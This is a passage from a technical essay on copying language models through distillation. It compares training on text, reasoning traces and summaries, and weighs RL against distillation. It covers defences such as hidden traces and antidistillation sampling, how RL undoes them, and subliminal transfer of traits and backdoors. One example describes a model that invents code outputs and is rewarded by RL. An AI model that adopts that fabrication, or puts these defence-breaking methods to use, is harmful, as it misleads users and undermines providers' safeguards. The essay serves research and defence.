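Sceptics argue that copying a model through its API takes too many queries. Soft targets give a probability for every token in the vocabulary, while text shows only the token that the teacher sampled. In the example about Australia's capital, a rival would need about 6,000 samples to estimate the probability of "purple" to within roughly 10%. The sceptics conclude that a rival would do better to spend its money on training its own model.

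The arithmetic is right, but a rival doesn't need to reconstruct the teacher's probabilities. It only needs text that moves its model in a useful direction. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, include a short proof of a point made earlier, that text carries the same signal as soft targets but with more noise. For a teacher $p$, a student $q$ and whole answers $x$, the usual distillation loss is

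$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\big[-\log q(x)\big] - H(p)$$

$H(p)$ is the teacher's entropy, which measures how varied its answers are. It doesn't depend on the student, so it doesn't affect training. The other term is an average over text the teacher writes, so training on samples of that text pushes the student, on average, in the same direction as training on the full probabilities. The sampling noise shrinks as the dataset grows. The proof assumes the teacher writes at a temperature of 1.

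It is unclear how much text is enough to train a copy. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a copy's abilities depend partly on how many outputs the copier obtains and how much computing it has for training, so volume matters, as sceptics argue. But for a rival that can't get soft targets (the teacher's probabilities for each possible next token), the more useful comparison is between text and its main alternative, reinforcement learning (RL). RL yields about one bit of information per attempt, since an attempt is either right or wrong. Javaheri and colleagues cite estimates of tens to thousands of bits for a written example.

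### Style without ability

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al., 2023) is the sceptics' best-known evidence. Gudibande and colleagues fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged about 70% of the outputs to be at least as good as ChatGPT's. But on automatic tests of knowledge and coding, the fine-tuned models closed little or none of the gap to ChatGPT, except on tasks that the training data covered heavily. They had learned ChatGPT's fluent, confident style but not its accuracy. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that developers would gain more from building a better base model than from collecting more imitation data.

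Training on another model's text can even lower a student's scores. *Why does off model SFT degrade capabilities*, a post on the forum LessWrong, examines this effect in students trained on the outputs of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. (SFT, or supervised fine-tuning, is ordinary training on examples.) The students usually recovered quickly after some further training on general chat answers they had generated before the imitation training. Those answers were unrelated to the tests, so the students had probably kept most of their ability but become less likely to use it.

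### What reasoning data changed

Copiers had better text to learn from once models began to write out long solutions. *The Trace Is the Teacher* (TheSequence, 2026) describes how DeepSeek had R1 write around 800,000 worked solutions, including false starts and corrections, and filtered them for correctness and readability. The scores given earlier show that the student models trained on these solutions learned far more than R1's style.

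Reasoning traces may be useful in large part because they include false starts. *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* (2026) analyses one artificial reasoning task mathematically. In that task, ordinary fine-tuning can leave a model needing exponentially more computation to find an answer. Fine-tuning on traces from a model already trained with RL avoids this, because those traces contain examples of backtracking (abandoning a wrong path and returning to an earlier point). They partly make up for a weakness of text-only training described earlier, that students get no practice at recovering from mistakes.

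DeepSeek owned its teacher and could use complete traces. An experiment in *The Distillation Game* (2026) is closer to a rival's position because its teachers were commercial models. Its student was Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta.

| What the student trained on | GSM8K (school mathematics) | MATH (competition problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Questions and final answers | 3.4% | 11.3% |
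| Gemini 3 Flash Preview's reasoning | 51.8% | 12.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6's reasoning | 53.6% | 16.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini's reasoning | 54.8% | 14.8% |

Training the student on the teacher's reasoning, rather than on final answers alone, raised its score a lot on the easy test but by only one to five points on the hard one. Summaries of the reasoning gave smaller but still worthwhile gains.

Some of the improvement on GSM8K probably comes from learning how to present an answer. Javaheri and colleagues report GSM8K scores of 0.8% and 21.1% for the same untrained Llama model in two of their experiments, presumably because they prompted it differently. A near-zero score may therefore understate a base model's mathematical ability.

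### Distillation, RL or both?

These students were all tested right after distillation. Javaheri and colleagues argue that a capable rival would keep training, because labs commonly follow distillation with RL, sometimes over several cycles. Their September 2026 paper compares distillation alone, RL alone, and distillation followed by RL.

The experiments used eight base models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. For each model, every method used the same mathematics training questions. For distillation, the student trained on one written solution per question, usually from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that had been trained with RL. The table gives average scores on GSM8K, Minerva Math and MATH500. The last two draw on the same collection of competition problems, so they are not independent tests.

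| Base model | Untrained | Distillation | RL | Distillation, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 24.3% | 35.8% | 40.3% | 41.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 34.5% | 61.1% | 64.6% | 65.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64.5% | 71.6% | 72.6% | 73.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.0% | 80.1% | 82.2% | – |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.2% | 84.7% | 79.3% | – |
| Gemma 2B | 10.6% | 13.5% | 14.7% | 21.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.2% | 19.8% | 24.3% | 30.5% |
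| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.1% | 36.6% | 64.7% | – |

RL beat distillation for seven of the eight models. The exception, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, often wrote Python code and then made up the code's output. RL reinforced this because the made-up output was often correct, while distillation removed it because the teacher never wrote code.

Distillation followed by RL scored highest wherever Javaheri and colleagues had enough computing to try it. Its lead over RL alone was 6.2 points for Llama-3.2-3B and 6.8 for Gemma, but only 0.5 to 1.3 for the Qwen models. Qwen2.5 models are known to improve in RL even when the rewards are meaningless, which suggests that RL mostly brings out mathematics they have already learned. A rival with a base model like that may gain very little in mathematics from another lab's outputs.

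Other researchers have reached the opposite conclusion about RL and distillation. *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (2025) describes training on a large model's traces as cheaper and notably more effective than RL for small models, and DeepSeek's own comparison at 32 billion parameters also favoured distillation. The quality of the RL seems to explain much of the disagreement. When Javaheri and colleagues tested existing 32B models, one distilled from R1 averaged 91.4%, which was below a model trained with a strong RL method (93.6%) but above one trained with SimpleRL-Zoo (85.1%), the existing RL framework they used for their own experiments.

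Their tests also cut answers off at 2,048 tokens, which may have lowered the scores of R1's student, since it learned from long traces. It scored 90.2% on MATH500 in these tests, while DeepSeek reported 94.3% for its own 32B student.

Changing the distillation did not reverse the result. Javaheri and colleagues tried other teachers, other questions, more solutions per question and repeated passes over the data, and gained a point or two at best. Keeping only correct solutions added less than a point for two Qwen models. In the same experiment, a third scored 18 points lower than in the main comparison, and the paper doesn't explain the drop. All these comparisons use the same questions for distillation and RL, but RL uses far more computing than fine-tuning on a few thousand solutions, so distillation may still be the better choice for a rival with few chips.

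### How distillation can raise the ceiling

If RL alone usually beats distillation alone, it is not obvious why distilling first should help. The explanation involves two ways of scoring a model. Pass@1 is the chance that it solves a problem in one attempt, which is ordinary accuracy. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ per attempt, then

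$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

and a test score is the average over all problems. With a large $k$, pass@k shows roughly which problems are within a model's reach at all.

Suppose a test has one easy problem and one hard one:

| Student | Chance on easy problem | Chance on hard problem | Pass@1 | Pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After RL | 0.90 | 0 | 45% | 50% |
| After distillation | 0.60 | 0.05 | 32.5% | 99.9% |

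The RL student is more accurate, but further RL can raise its accuracy only to 50%, because it never solves the hard problem and there is no success to reinforce. The distilled student solves that problem one time in 20. If training samples eight attempts per problem, at least one attempt at the hard problem will succeed about a third of the time. Each success makes the next more likely, so RL could eventually bring this student's accuracy close to 100%.

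Javaheri and colleagues found this pattern in real models. They sampled 256 answers to every question and calculated pass@k for $k$ up to 128. RL improved pass@1 more than distillation did, but distillation improved pass@k more at high $k$. *Defenses Against Stealing Reasoning Must Consider the Reasoning Boundary*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, reports the same pattern and calls the ceiling a model's reasoning boundary. It concludes that tests of a defence against copying should measure the copy at that boundary, because ordinary accuracy can miss abilities that later RL will bring out. The two papers' arguments are so similar that they probably shouldn't count as independent evidence.

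Training a student on a teacher's text minimizes forward KL divergence, so the student learns approaches it would rarely have tried, but it also makes more mistakes than it would with reverse KL.

RL behaves more like reverse KL. Imagine a perfect teacher that writes answer $x$ with probability proportional to $\exp(r(x)/\beta)$, where $r$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. For this teacher,

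$$\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}[r(x)] - \beta H(q) + \text{constant}$$

Minimizing this is the same as maximizing reward plus a bonus of size $\beta$ for variety. The student can do well by repeating a few solutions that work, and it loses little by ignoring the rest. Javaheri and colleagues offer this explanation of their results only as speculation.

Distillation does not always widen the range of problems a student can solve. In *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025), small students trained on a teacher's answers sometimes became more accurate without becoming able to solve more problems, and did worse on the hardest ones. The paper conjectures that the range widens only when the teacher's text contains knowledge that is new to the student, and that reasoning habits alone improve accuracy. This would also fit the small gains of the Qwen models, which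 had probably already seen most of the relevant mathematics. *Solving Without Stopping*, discussed earlier, found that on-policy distillation rarely widened the range, which is what the theory predicts for reverse KL, an objective that on-policy distillation often uses.

### Summaries against full traces

Javaheri and colleagues also tested how well showing summaries instead of raw reasoning protects providers when the copier also trains the student with RL. They used the 14B Qwen model as the teacher and Llama-3.2-3B as the student. Other models summarised the teacher's solutions, then wrote full-length solutions from the summaries. One copy of the student trained on the original traces and another on the reconstructed ones.

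| Training | GSM8K | Minerva Math | MATH500 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL only | 40.7% | 17.3% | 14.8% | 24.3% |
| Full traces | 33.4% | 13.7% | 12.4% | 19.8% |
| Reconstructed traces | 24.0% | 10.3% | 10.4% | 14.9% |
| Full traces, then RL | 48.7% | 23.6% | 19.4% | 30.5% |
| Reconstructed traces, then RL | 36.7% | 22.5% | 21.0% | 26.7% |
| Full traces, two rounds | 48.4% | 26.1% | 22.4% | 32.3% |
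| Reconstructed traces, two rounds | 49.0% | 23.5% | 20.6% | 31.0% |

Before RL, the student trained on full traces scored higher on every test than the one trained on reconstructed traces. After RL, the two were about level on the harder tests. The student trained on reconstructed traces scored 1.1 points lower on Minerva Math and 1.6 points (eight questions) higher on MATH500. Javaheri and colleagues conclude that summaries leak enough information to pass on the same reasoning ability as full traces.

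That conclusion rests on the two harder tests, which the researchers chose to emphasise because a rival would want help with difficult problems. On those tests, the reconstructed traces improved the student's score over RL alone by as much as the full traces did. On GSM8K, the student with reconstructed traces scored 12 points lower than the student with full traces, and lower than with RL alone. Averaged over all three tests, the reconstructed traces added 2.4 points over RL alone, which is 39% of the 6.2 points that the full traces added.

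After a second round of distillation and RL on harder questions, the student trained on reconstructed traces caught up on GSM8K but fell about two points behind on each of the harder tests. Full traces may therefore have an advantage that appears only once the student is good enough to use it.

Two further experiments show that the useful information came from the summaries, but that the student needed it in the form of full solutions. When the model that wrote the reconstructed solutions worked without the summaries, its solutions gave the student no benefit on hard problems after RL. A student trained directly on the summaries scored higher at first but ended up no better than one trained with RL alone.

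Javaheri and colleagues repeated the test with Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3.6 Flash as teachers. They also had the hidden traces for the Claude and GPT models, obtained through a security flaw that they reported to the providers. After RL, students trained on the reconstructed traces again performed about as well as students trained on the full ones. With full traces, the student averaged 29.1% with Claude as the teacher and 28.8% with GPT-5 mini. It had averaged 30.5% with the much weaker 14B Qwen model, so this student gained nothing extra from a commercial teacher. When Claude reasoned for longer, its traces helped slightly more but cost about 2.6 times as much to collect.

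All the results on summaries come from a single student model. Qwen2.5 students reached the same scores after RL whether they were distilled from full traces, from reconstructed traces or not at all, and two other small models were too weak for the test to work. The results show that hiding the reasoning isn't a reliable defence, but they are too narrow to establish that a summary is generally as good as a trace.

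### Degraded outputs after RL

A provider can also alter a model's text slightly so that student models learn poorly from it. Javaheri and colleagues tested one such method, antidistillation sampling, at several strengths, measured by how much accuracy the teacher lost. The table gives the students' average scores.

| Teacher's relative loss of accuracy | Qwen2.5-0.5B before RL | Qwen2.5-0.5B after RL | Llama-3.2-3B before RL | Llama-3.2-3B after RL |
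|---|---|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 24.3% | 40.3% | 12.1% | 24.3% |
| None | 38.0% | 40.6% | 18.5% | 27.9% |
| 10% | 34.9% | 40.8% | 17.1% | 22.3% |
| 30% | 30.7% | 41.3% | 14.0% | 21.4% |
| 86% | 13.1% | 34.3% | – | – |

With the Qwen student, mild degradation that caused a 30% loss in the teacher lowered the student's score by 7.3 points before RL but had no effect after RL. Javaheri and colleagues present this as evidence that tests without RL give a false sense of security.

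That experiment left little to protect, though, because after RL even the clean outputs had raised the Qwen student's average by only 0.3 points over RL alone. Llama was a better test because clean outputs gave it a lasting benefit of 3.6 points. The protection still worked there, and students trained on degraded outputs finished below the student that had skipped distillation. Javaheri and colleagues suggest that these students simply had a worse teacher. That may be true, but the result would still satisfy a provider trying to frustrate a rival. A stronger objection is that few labs would accept making their own model 10% less accurate.

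### OpenAI's conflicting result

On 20 November 2026, OpenAI published an experiment that seems to contradict the finding on summaries. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes it. An "Astra-class" teacher performed programming and defensive cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI then trained two copies of one student model, one on the teacher's complete reasoning and the other on the summaries that users see. It gave both students a light round of reinforcement learning and evaluated them on two cybersecurity tests.

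| Test | Summaries, before RL | Full traces, before RL | Summaries, after RL | Full traces, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 13.9% | 20.3% | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| SEC-bench Pro | 1.5% | 13.3% | 30.6% | 38.4% |

The student with full traces stayed ahead after RL, by 9.8 and 7.8 points. OpenAI concluded that protecting exact reasoning limits how much ability a copier can obtain. But the scores also support one of Javaheri and colleagues' main points, that testing students before RL can give misleading results. On SEC-bench Pro, the student with summaries scored about a ninth as high as the other student before RL and four-fifths as high afterwards. The reported scores include no student that went straight to RL, so they don't show how much either kind of text contributed.

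The two experiments differ in almost every respect:

| | Javaheri and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Mathematics | Coding and cybersecurity |
| Student | Llama-3.2-3B | Undisclosed size |
| Text based on summaries | Rewritten as full solutions | Summaries as users see them |
| Longest output in tests | 2,048 tokens | About 520,000 tokens, by a weighted count |
| Full traces' lead after RL | None on the harder tests at first, about 2 points after a second round | 8 to 10 points |

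The two experiments used the summaries differently, which removes much of the conflict between them. OpenAI's student apparently trained on the summaries as they were. Javaheri and colleagues tried that too, and their student gained nothing that lasted through RL. Both experiments therefore found that full traces work better than unprocessed summaries. They would conflict only if reconstructed solutions also failed in OpenAI's setting, which neither experiment tested.

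O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, describes OpenAI's summaries as high-level. The summaries in the mathematics experiments could omit little, because the reasoning was so short. At the usual setting, half of Claude's hidden traces were no longer than about 175 tokens, roughly a paragraph. A few sentences can preserve nearly every step of reasoning that short, but not of a long search through a program for a security flaw. The results in mathematics may therefore not carry over to long tasks, even if a rival rewrites the summaries.

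How much a rival can learn from a model's outputs probably depends on the task. A written solution to a mathematics problem usually repeats most of the reasoning behind it, whereas a working piece of code doesn't show which approaches failed or why the model abandoned them. *TraceForge* (2026) notes that an earlier method for reconstructing traces gave weaker results in coding, and that the researchers linked this to a mismatch in style and format. Javaheri and colleagues expect their approach to work for coding agents too, because agents produce a lot of visible text between steps, but they tested only mathematics. These experiments can't separate the effect of the task from that of longer reasoning.

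OpenAI's result reversed when its students had a lower limit on the length of their own reasoning. With a limit of about 16,000 tokens, the student trained on summaries scored 18.0% on ExploitBench after RL, while the one trained on full traces scored 13.6%. Full traces may teach a long, exploratory style of reasoning that helps only when the student has enough tokens to finish. The mathematics tests had a far lower limit, so such a benefit might not have appeared there.

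A stronger student may be able to learn details that a small one can't. The gap that opened in the second round of the mathematics experiment suggests this, and OpenAI's student must be far more capable than a 3B Llama model if it can make good use of half a million tokens on a security problem. But no one has compared summaries with full traces in small and large students on the same task. OpenAI says it will repeat its experiment with other students and training methods.

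## How much of the teacher reaches the rival through the student?

The losses in the two steps multiply, as long as both steps use the same baseline. Earlier, the baseline for a student was the same small model trained without the teacher. For the whole chain, the useful baseline is what the rival model would score from its own data and training, without any of the student's outputs. Call that score $B$, and let $T$, $S$ and $V$ be the scores of the teacher, the student, and the rival after it has trained on the student's outputs. Then

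$$\frac{V-B}{T-B} = \frac{S-B}{T-B}\times\frac{V-B}{S-B}$$

In an invented example, the rival's baseline is 40, the teacher scores 80, the student scores 70, and the rival ends up with 58. The student has 30 points of the teacher's 40-point lead over the baseline, or 75%. The rival gains 18 points, which is 60% of the student's lead over the baseline and 45% of the teacher's.

### What withholding denies a rival

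Suppose the rival had trained on the teacher's outputs instead and again made up 60% of the lead. It would have scored 64, a gain of 24 points. The student's outputs gave it 18, so withholding the teacher denied it 6 of those 24 points.

This assumes that the rival learns as efficiently from the teacher as from the student. If retention from the stronger teacher fell to 50%, direct access would take the rival only to 60, and withholding the teacher would deny it 2 points. The table adds two more cases, also with invented numbers.

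| Rival's baseline | Retention from student | Retention from teacher | Score via student | Score via teacher | Points denied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60% | 60% | 58 | 64 | 6 of 24 |
| 40 | 60% | 50% | 58 | 60 | 2 of 20 |
| 40 | 60% | 45% | 58 | 58 | 0 of 18 |
| 65 | 60% | 60% | 68 | 74 | 6 of 9 |

If retention from the teacher fell below 45%, the rival would do better with the student's outputs than with the teacher's. When retention is the same for both, withholding the teacher denies the rival $r(T-S)$ points, where $r$ is the retention. This loss doesn't depend on the rival's baseline, so a strong rival loses as many points as a weak one, but those points are a larger share of what the strong rival could have gained. On this arithmetic, withholding a teacher matters most against rivals that are already close to the student's performance.

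The 45% doesn't measure what the teacher contributed. In the earlier retention example, the student that scored 70 would have scored 60 without its teacher. At the same 60% retention, that weaker student's outputs would have raised the rival's score to 52. The teacher accounts for only 6 of the 18 points the rival gained, and the other 12 come from the rest of the student's training.

An average score also doesn't show which abilities the rival acquired. The teacher's 10-point lead over the student may come entirely from long software tasks, which the rival can't learn from the student's outputs.

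### Do rivals learn less from a stronger teacher?

The capacity gap makes a drop in retention plausible, and some experiments with written solutions show an even bigger effect. In *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) had 11 reasoning models write solutions to the same 5,000 mathematics problems, then trained five smaller base models on each set of solutions. The table compares two of the teachers, both from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, by average score on four mathematics tests.

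| Model trained on the solutions | Qwen3-8B as teacher | Qwen3-235B-Thinking as teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 74.6 | 71.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.5 | 22.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.0 | 45.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 61.2 | 53.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 34.2 | 26.4 |
| *Teacher's own score* | *82.5* | *91.2* |

The larger teacher scored nearly 9 points higher than the smaller one, yet all five student models gained 3 to 8 points less from it. Across all 11 teachers, how well a teacher taught was weakly correlated with its own score (an average rank correlation of 0.23) and almost uncorrelated with its size (0.01).

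A measure of how well the solutions fit the learner predicted the results much better, with a correlation of 0.86. The most useful solutions contained tokens that the learner gave a low probability but still ranked high among the alternatives. A small released student may well write text that fits another small model better than the teacher's text would.

Other comparisons disagree, even about the same teachers. In *OpenThoughts* (2025), the 32-billion-parameter model QwQ was a better teacher than DeepSeek-R1 by 1.9% in coding and 2.6% in mathematics, although R1 was 23% ahead on one of the science tests. In *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), which took its prompts from the same project, QwQ was the worst of three teachers and an updated R1 was the best. In *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026), the strongest teacher produced the lowest-scoring student (19.7), and a mid-ranked teacher produced the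 highest-scoring one (22.8).

The results of Kajitsuka and colleagues suggest that the size of the gap between the teachers may explain part of the disagreement. The stage of training matters too. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (Lu and Liu, 2026) found that in pretraining, the best teacher for a 1.7-billion-parameter student was a model of the same size trained on six times as much data. But *Ministral 3* reports that a stronger teacher helped in later training, which is where a rival would use another lab's outputs.

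Withholding the teacher therefore probably denies a rival little when the student is nearly as good, as Maverick was on Meta's launch benchmarks, and more when the teacher can do things the student can't. The comparisons by Yang, Lai and colleagues also used complete reasoning traces and stopped before RL, and RL can change which training data looks best.

### What information theory limits

A standard result called the data-processing inequality puts a limit on the chain. Let $M_T$, $M_S$ and $M_V$ stand for the teacher, the student and the rival as models, not for their scores. Let $O$ be the student's outputs that the rival trains on, and let $D$ be the training data that the models share, such as public web text. Then

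$$I(M_T; M_V \mid D)\;\le\; I(M_T; O \mid D)\;\le\; I(M_T; M_S \mid D)$$

Here $I(X;Y\mid D)$ is the mutual information between $X$ and $Y$, the number of bits that one reveals about the other to someone who already knows $D$. The rival can't contain more information about the teacher than the student's outputs do, and the outputs can't contain more than the student does.

The proof takes two lines. The information that the student and the rival jointly hold about the teacher can be split up in two ways:

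$$I(M_T;M_S\mid D)+I(M_T;M_V\mid M_S,D)=I(M_T;M_V\mid D)+I(M_T;M_S\mid M_V,D)$$

If the student is the only channel, the rival contains no information about the teacher beyond what is in the student, so the second term on the left is zero. The last term can't be negative, so $I(M_T;M_V\mid D)$ is at most $I(M_T;M_S\mid D)$. The same argument applies to the outputs.

The result assumes that $D$ covers all the data the models share and that the student is the only channel from the teacher to the rival. If teacher and rival both learned from the same encyclopedia that Canberra is the capital of Australia, this shouldn't count as information that leaked through the student. The second condition fails if selected partners can use the teacher and pass on its answers, if employees take details of it to another company, or if the rival also queries a second model that the same teacher trained. A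 second student can be included by letting $M_S$ stand for both students together.

Even when both conditions hold, the inequality limits the rival's information about the teacher, but not the rival's ability. Suppose the teacher has memorised an obscure serial number that is absent from the shared data and that the student never learned. No number of queries to the student will recover it. But if the teacher can write a program that the student can't, the rival may still learn to write it through its own RL, because it can run its attempts and see which work. In the invented example, the rival's own data and RL might take it from 58 to 75, past the student's 70, without adding any information about the teacher.

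The number of bits a rival learns about a teacher also doesn't determine how much its test scores improve. Much of that information may be about the teacher's phrasing and habits, which don't improve the rival's ability. But a few bits that bring a hard problem within reach can matter a great deal once RL builds on them, as Javaheri and colleagues' work suggests. The inequality gives only a direction and is compatible with a chain that loses nothing or one that loses everything, so measuring the loss takes experiments.

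### What happened when researchers repeated distillation

Performance doesn't have to fall each time one model teaches another. In *Training Deep Neural Networks in Generations*, Yang, Xie and colleagues (2018) trained an image classifier, used it to teach a new network of the same design, and repeated the process. Accuracy on 10,000 test images went from 71.55% for the original to 71.41%, 72.30%, 72.26% and 72.52% for the next four generations. They note that accuracy in such chains usually rises for a few generations, levels off and then falls.

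The total gain is only 97 images, so some of it may be noise. Each generation trained on the correct labels as well as its predecessor's soft targets, so new information entered at every step. A rival's own data likewise adds new information in the chain from teacher to rival.

A less accurate first teacher led to a better student. When Yang, Xie and colleagues trained the original network to spread some probability over similar-looking classes, its accuracy fell, but the best student in the chain that followed reached 73.7% accuracy, compared with 72.6% in the ordinary chain.

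In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team repeatedly distilled agents that play games in a simulated 3D world. For its first 4 billion steps, a new agent learned partly by on-policy distillation from a trained teacher, then continued with RL alone. An agent taught this way did much better than an identical one trained from scratch, even when the team counted the teacher's experience toward the student's total. The first round of distillation helped most, with diminishing returns after that.

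The teachers in this experiment were no larger than their students. An agent with 265 million parameters did poorly without a teacher, but with help from a 23-million-parameter teacher it overtook that teacher. The team suspects that distillation keeps an agent from learning poor representations early in training. If so, the teacher mainly provided a better start, and RL produced the later ability. A rival could likewise use a weaker student to give its own model a better start.

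A teacher's influence can also survive extensive further training. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) tested 12 public models that other developers built by further training two of DeepSeek-R1's students. R1's signature was detectable in the responses of all 12 models, on both sets of test prompts, and in some models it was stronger than in the student they were built from. But these developers started from the students' weights. A rival that has only a model's outputs inherits much less, so the result is weak evidence about the step from student to rival.

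### Subliminal learning

The longest chain in a language model comes from research on subliminal learning, in which a student picks up a trait of its teacher from data that has nothing to do with that trait. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, followed one such trait for ten generations:

1. They fine-tuned a copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 90 examples until it named the owl whenever it had to choose an animal.
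2. This teacher continued 30,000 short sequences of random numbers, and a filter discarded every answer that contained words.
3. A fresh copy of the original Qwen model trained on the remaining numbers and became the next teacher.
4. They repeated the second and third steps up to generation ten.

They ran three such chains and tested each generation on 20 prompts about choosing an animal. They also measured how far each model's internal activations had shifted in the direction produced by owl training.

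| Model | Answers that mention owls | Internal shift, where the first teacher is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen model | 0% | 0 |
| First teacher | 100% | 1 |
| Generation 1 | 55.6% | 0.71–0.80 |
| Generation 10 | 21.1% | 0.56–0.58 |

The nine steps after the first kept an average of about 90% of owl mentions. If every step had lost as large a share as the first, only 0.3% of answers would have mentioned owls by generation ten.

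The first step of a chain may not always lose the most. In the owl chain, the first teacher learned from text about owls, while every later model learned from numbers, and a preference that has already passed through numbers once may be in a form that numbers carry well. In the chain from a withheld teacher to a rival, the student learns from soft targets and full traces, but the rival learns only from finished text, so the larger loss could come at the second step.

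The trait may also decay faster than it did in these three chains. Vo and colleagues chose the first teacher in two of them because most of its answers passed the filter. Among eight teachers that differed only in their random seed, the share of answers that passed ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%. In a fourth chain, the teacher wrote mostly words, few of its answers passed, and the trait died out.

Tests of behaviour can miss an inherited trait. When Vo and colleagues removed the default system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation), the generation-ten model stopped mentioning owls, though its internal shift remained. When they added that shift to the original model's activations under the same conditions, the original model mentioned owls in 19% of its answers.

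### Why a rival's different base model matters

Subliminal learning seems to work because teacher and student start from the same parameters. Fine-tuning moves the teacher a short distance from there. When the student learns to reproduce the teacher's numbers, its parameters tend to move in a similar direction, so it also picks up other parts of the teacher's behaviour. According to Vo and colleagues, Cloud and colleagues, who discovered the effect, proved a version of this, in which a small enough step of imitation from a shared starting point can't take the student further from the teacher, as measured by the teacher's training loss. In their experiments, the effect required a shared or closely matched base model.

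A rival normally has a different base model, so training it on the same numbers would change its parameters in ways that have no particular connection to owls. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their commercial models private, so a rival can't start from them. But if a student is built on a public model, a rival can start from that model too. DeepSeek based R1's students on Qwen and Llama, and anyone can train the same Qwen model on the outputs of a Qwen-based student.

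Researchers have not fully settled whether the teacher and student need a shared base. According to Vo and colleagues, Aden-Ali and colleagues found that traits can cross between different architectures when the data is ordinary language, and suggested that earlier attempts across models had mostly failed partly because they used number sequences. A rival trains on ordinary language, so this finding could apply to it. Other researchers doubt that the effect is general even with a shared base. The ten-generation study trained only a small set of added parameters, and Nief and colleagues found that the effect disappeared when they trained the whole network instead.

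A liking for owls is also much simpler to pass on than the ability to prove theorems. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) comes closer to testing whether ability is passed on. Its teachers had trained on benchmark material, and every student improved on GPQA, even when it saw only number sequences from its teacher. In one case of sequence-level distillation, a Gemma student went from 29.3% to 35.9%. These figures match 58 and 71 correct answers on the 198-question version of the test, so the gain is probably about 13 questions. Some teachers also had a backdoor that made them refuse when a trigger appeared in the prompt. They refused almost every time, but students that learned from their text or numbers refused hardly more often than the base model. Whether a student picks up one property of its teacher is therefore a poor guide to whether it picks up another.

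### Theories of repeated distillation

Two papers from one research group in China use statistical physics to predict what happens over many generations of distillation. Both reduce a model to a single decision, whether to answer or refuse a request, and divide requests into harmless and hazardous. *Information-Theoretic Reliability-Safety Bounds and Finite-Alignment Dynamics in AI Knowledge Distillation* (Yi, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gives exact formulas for two kinds of chain.

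In one kind, every generation starts from the same untrained student. For requests of one type, let $p_n$ be the probability that generation $n$ answers. Suppose the student answers with probability $u$ when its teacher would answer and $v$ when its teacher would refuse. The formula can then be written as

$$p_n = u\,p_{n-1} + v\,(1-p_{n-1})$$

The probability settles at $p_* = v/(1-u+v)$, and each generation's distance from that value is $u-v$ times the previous one's. For example, suppose $u$ is 0.9, $v$ is 0.2, and the first teacher answers 98% of harmless requests. The next two generations answer 89% and 82%, and later ones approach 67%. The first teacher's influence shrinks toward zero, and the final value depends on the student's starting point and how closely it imitates.

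In the other kind of chain, the models shrink. Each student begins with a fraction $1-\alpha$ of its teacher's tendencies and then learns from the teacher with imitation strength $\gamma$. The ability to tell hazardous requests from harmless ones survives only if $\alpha$ is below

$$\alpha_c = \frac{\tanh\gamma}{1+\tanh\gamma}$$

This threshold is always below one half, so if each student in a chain starts with less than half of its teacher's tendencies, the chain ends with a model that answers half of all requests, whatever they are. This happens no matter how much the students imitate their teachers. An earlier paper, *Reliability-Safety Trade-off in AI Distillation* (Du, Yi and colleagues, 2026), assumes weak imitation and finds a third possibility, in which the ability survives only if the first teacher had enough of it.

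The mathematics follows from its assumptions, but they fit a rival badly. A rival doesn't begin with a fixed share of the student's tendencies, and it may be larger than the student. It also adds its own data and RL. The formulas omit both, although new labels and RL kept performance up in the 2018 and 2023 experiments. Most of the predictions are about the end of a long chain, but the chain from teacher to rival has only two steps. A single decision to answer or refuse is also a crude proxy for solving a hard problem, which takes many correct steps.

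The supporting data doesn't test the predictions about distillation. Du et al. and Yi et al. compare their formulas with published results on making a model more or less willing to refuse. The formulas' trade-off between answering harmless requests and refusing hazardous ones matched those results well, but the results concern individual models, not successive generations.

The owl chains also restarted from the same model each time, but they don't fit the first formula well. With an end point near zero, the formula implies that each generation keeps a constant share of the trait, but in the experiment that share rose from about 86% in the earlier generations to 93% in the later ones. The comparison is loose because the theory is about refusals.

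### The missing experiment

The most direct test of what withholding the teacher achieves is to train one copy of a rival model on the teacher's outputs and a matched copy on the outputs of the teacher's student. No known published experiment has done this at close to the scale of a commercial model.

*LANTERN* (2025) describes a small test of two-step distillation at LinkedIn, where a 7-billion-parameter model explains how well a person fits a job. The researchers tried teaching a 0.5-billion-parameter model to do the same, both directly and through a student of intermediate size. ROUGE-1 measures how much the wording of the final model's explanations overlaps with that of reference explanations from a teacher.

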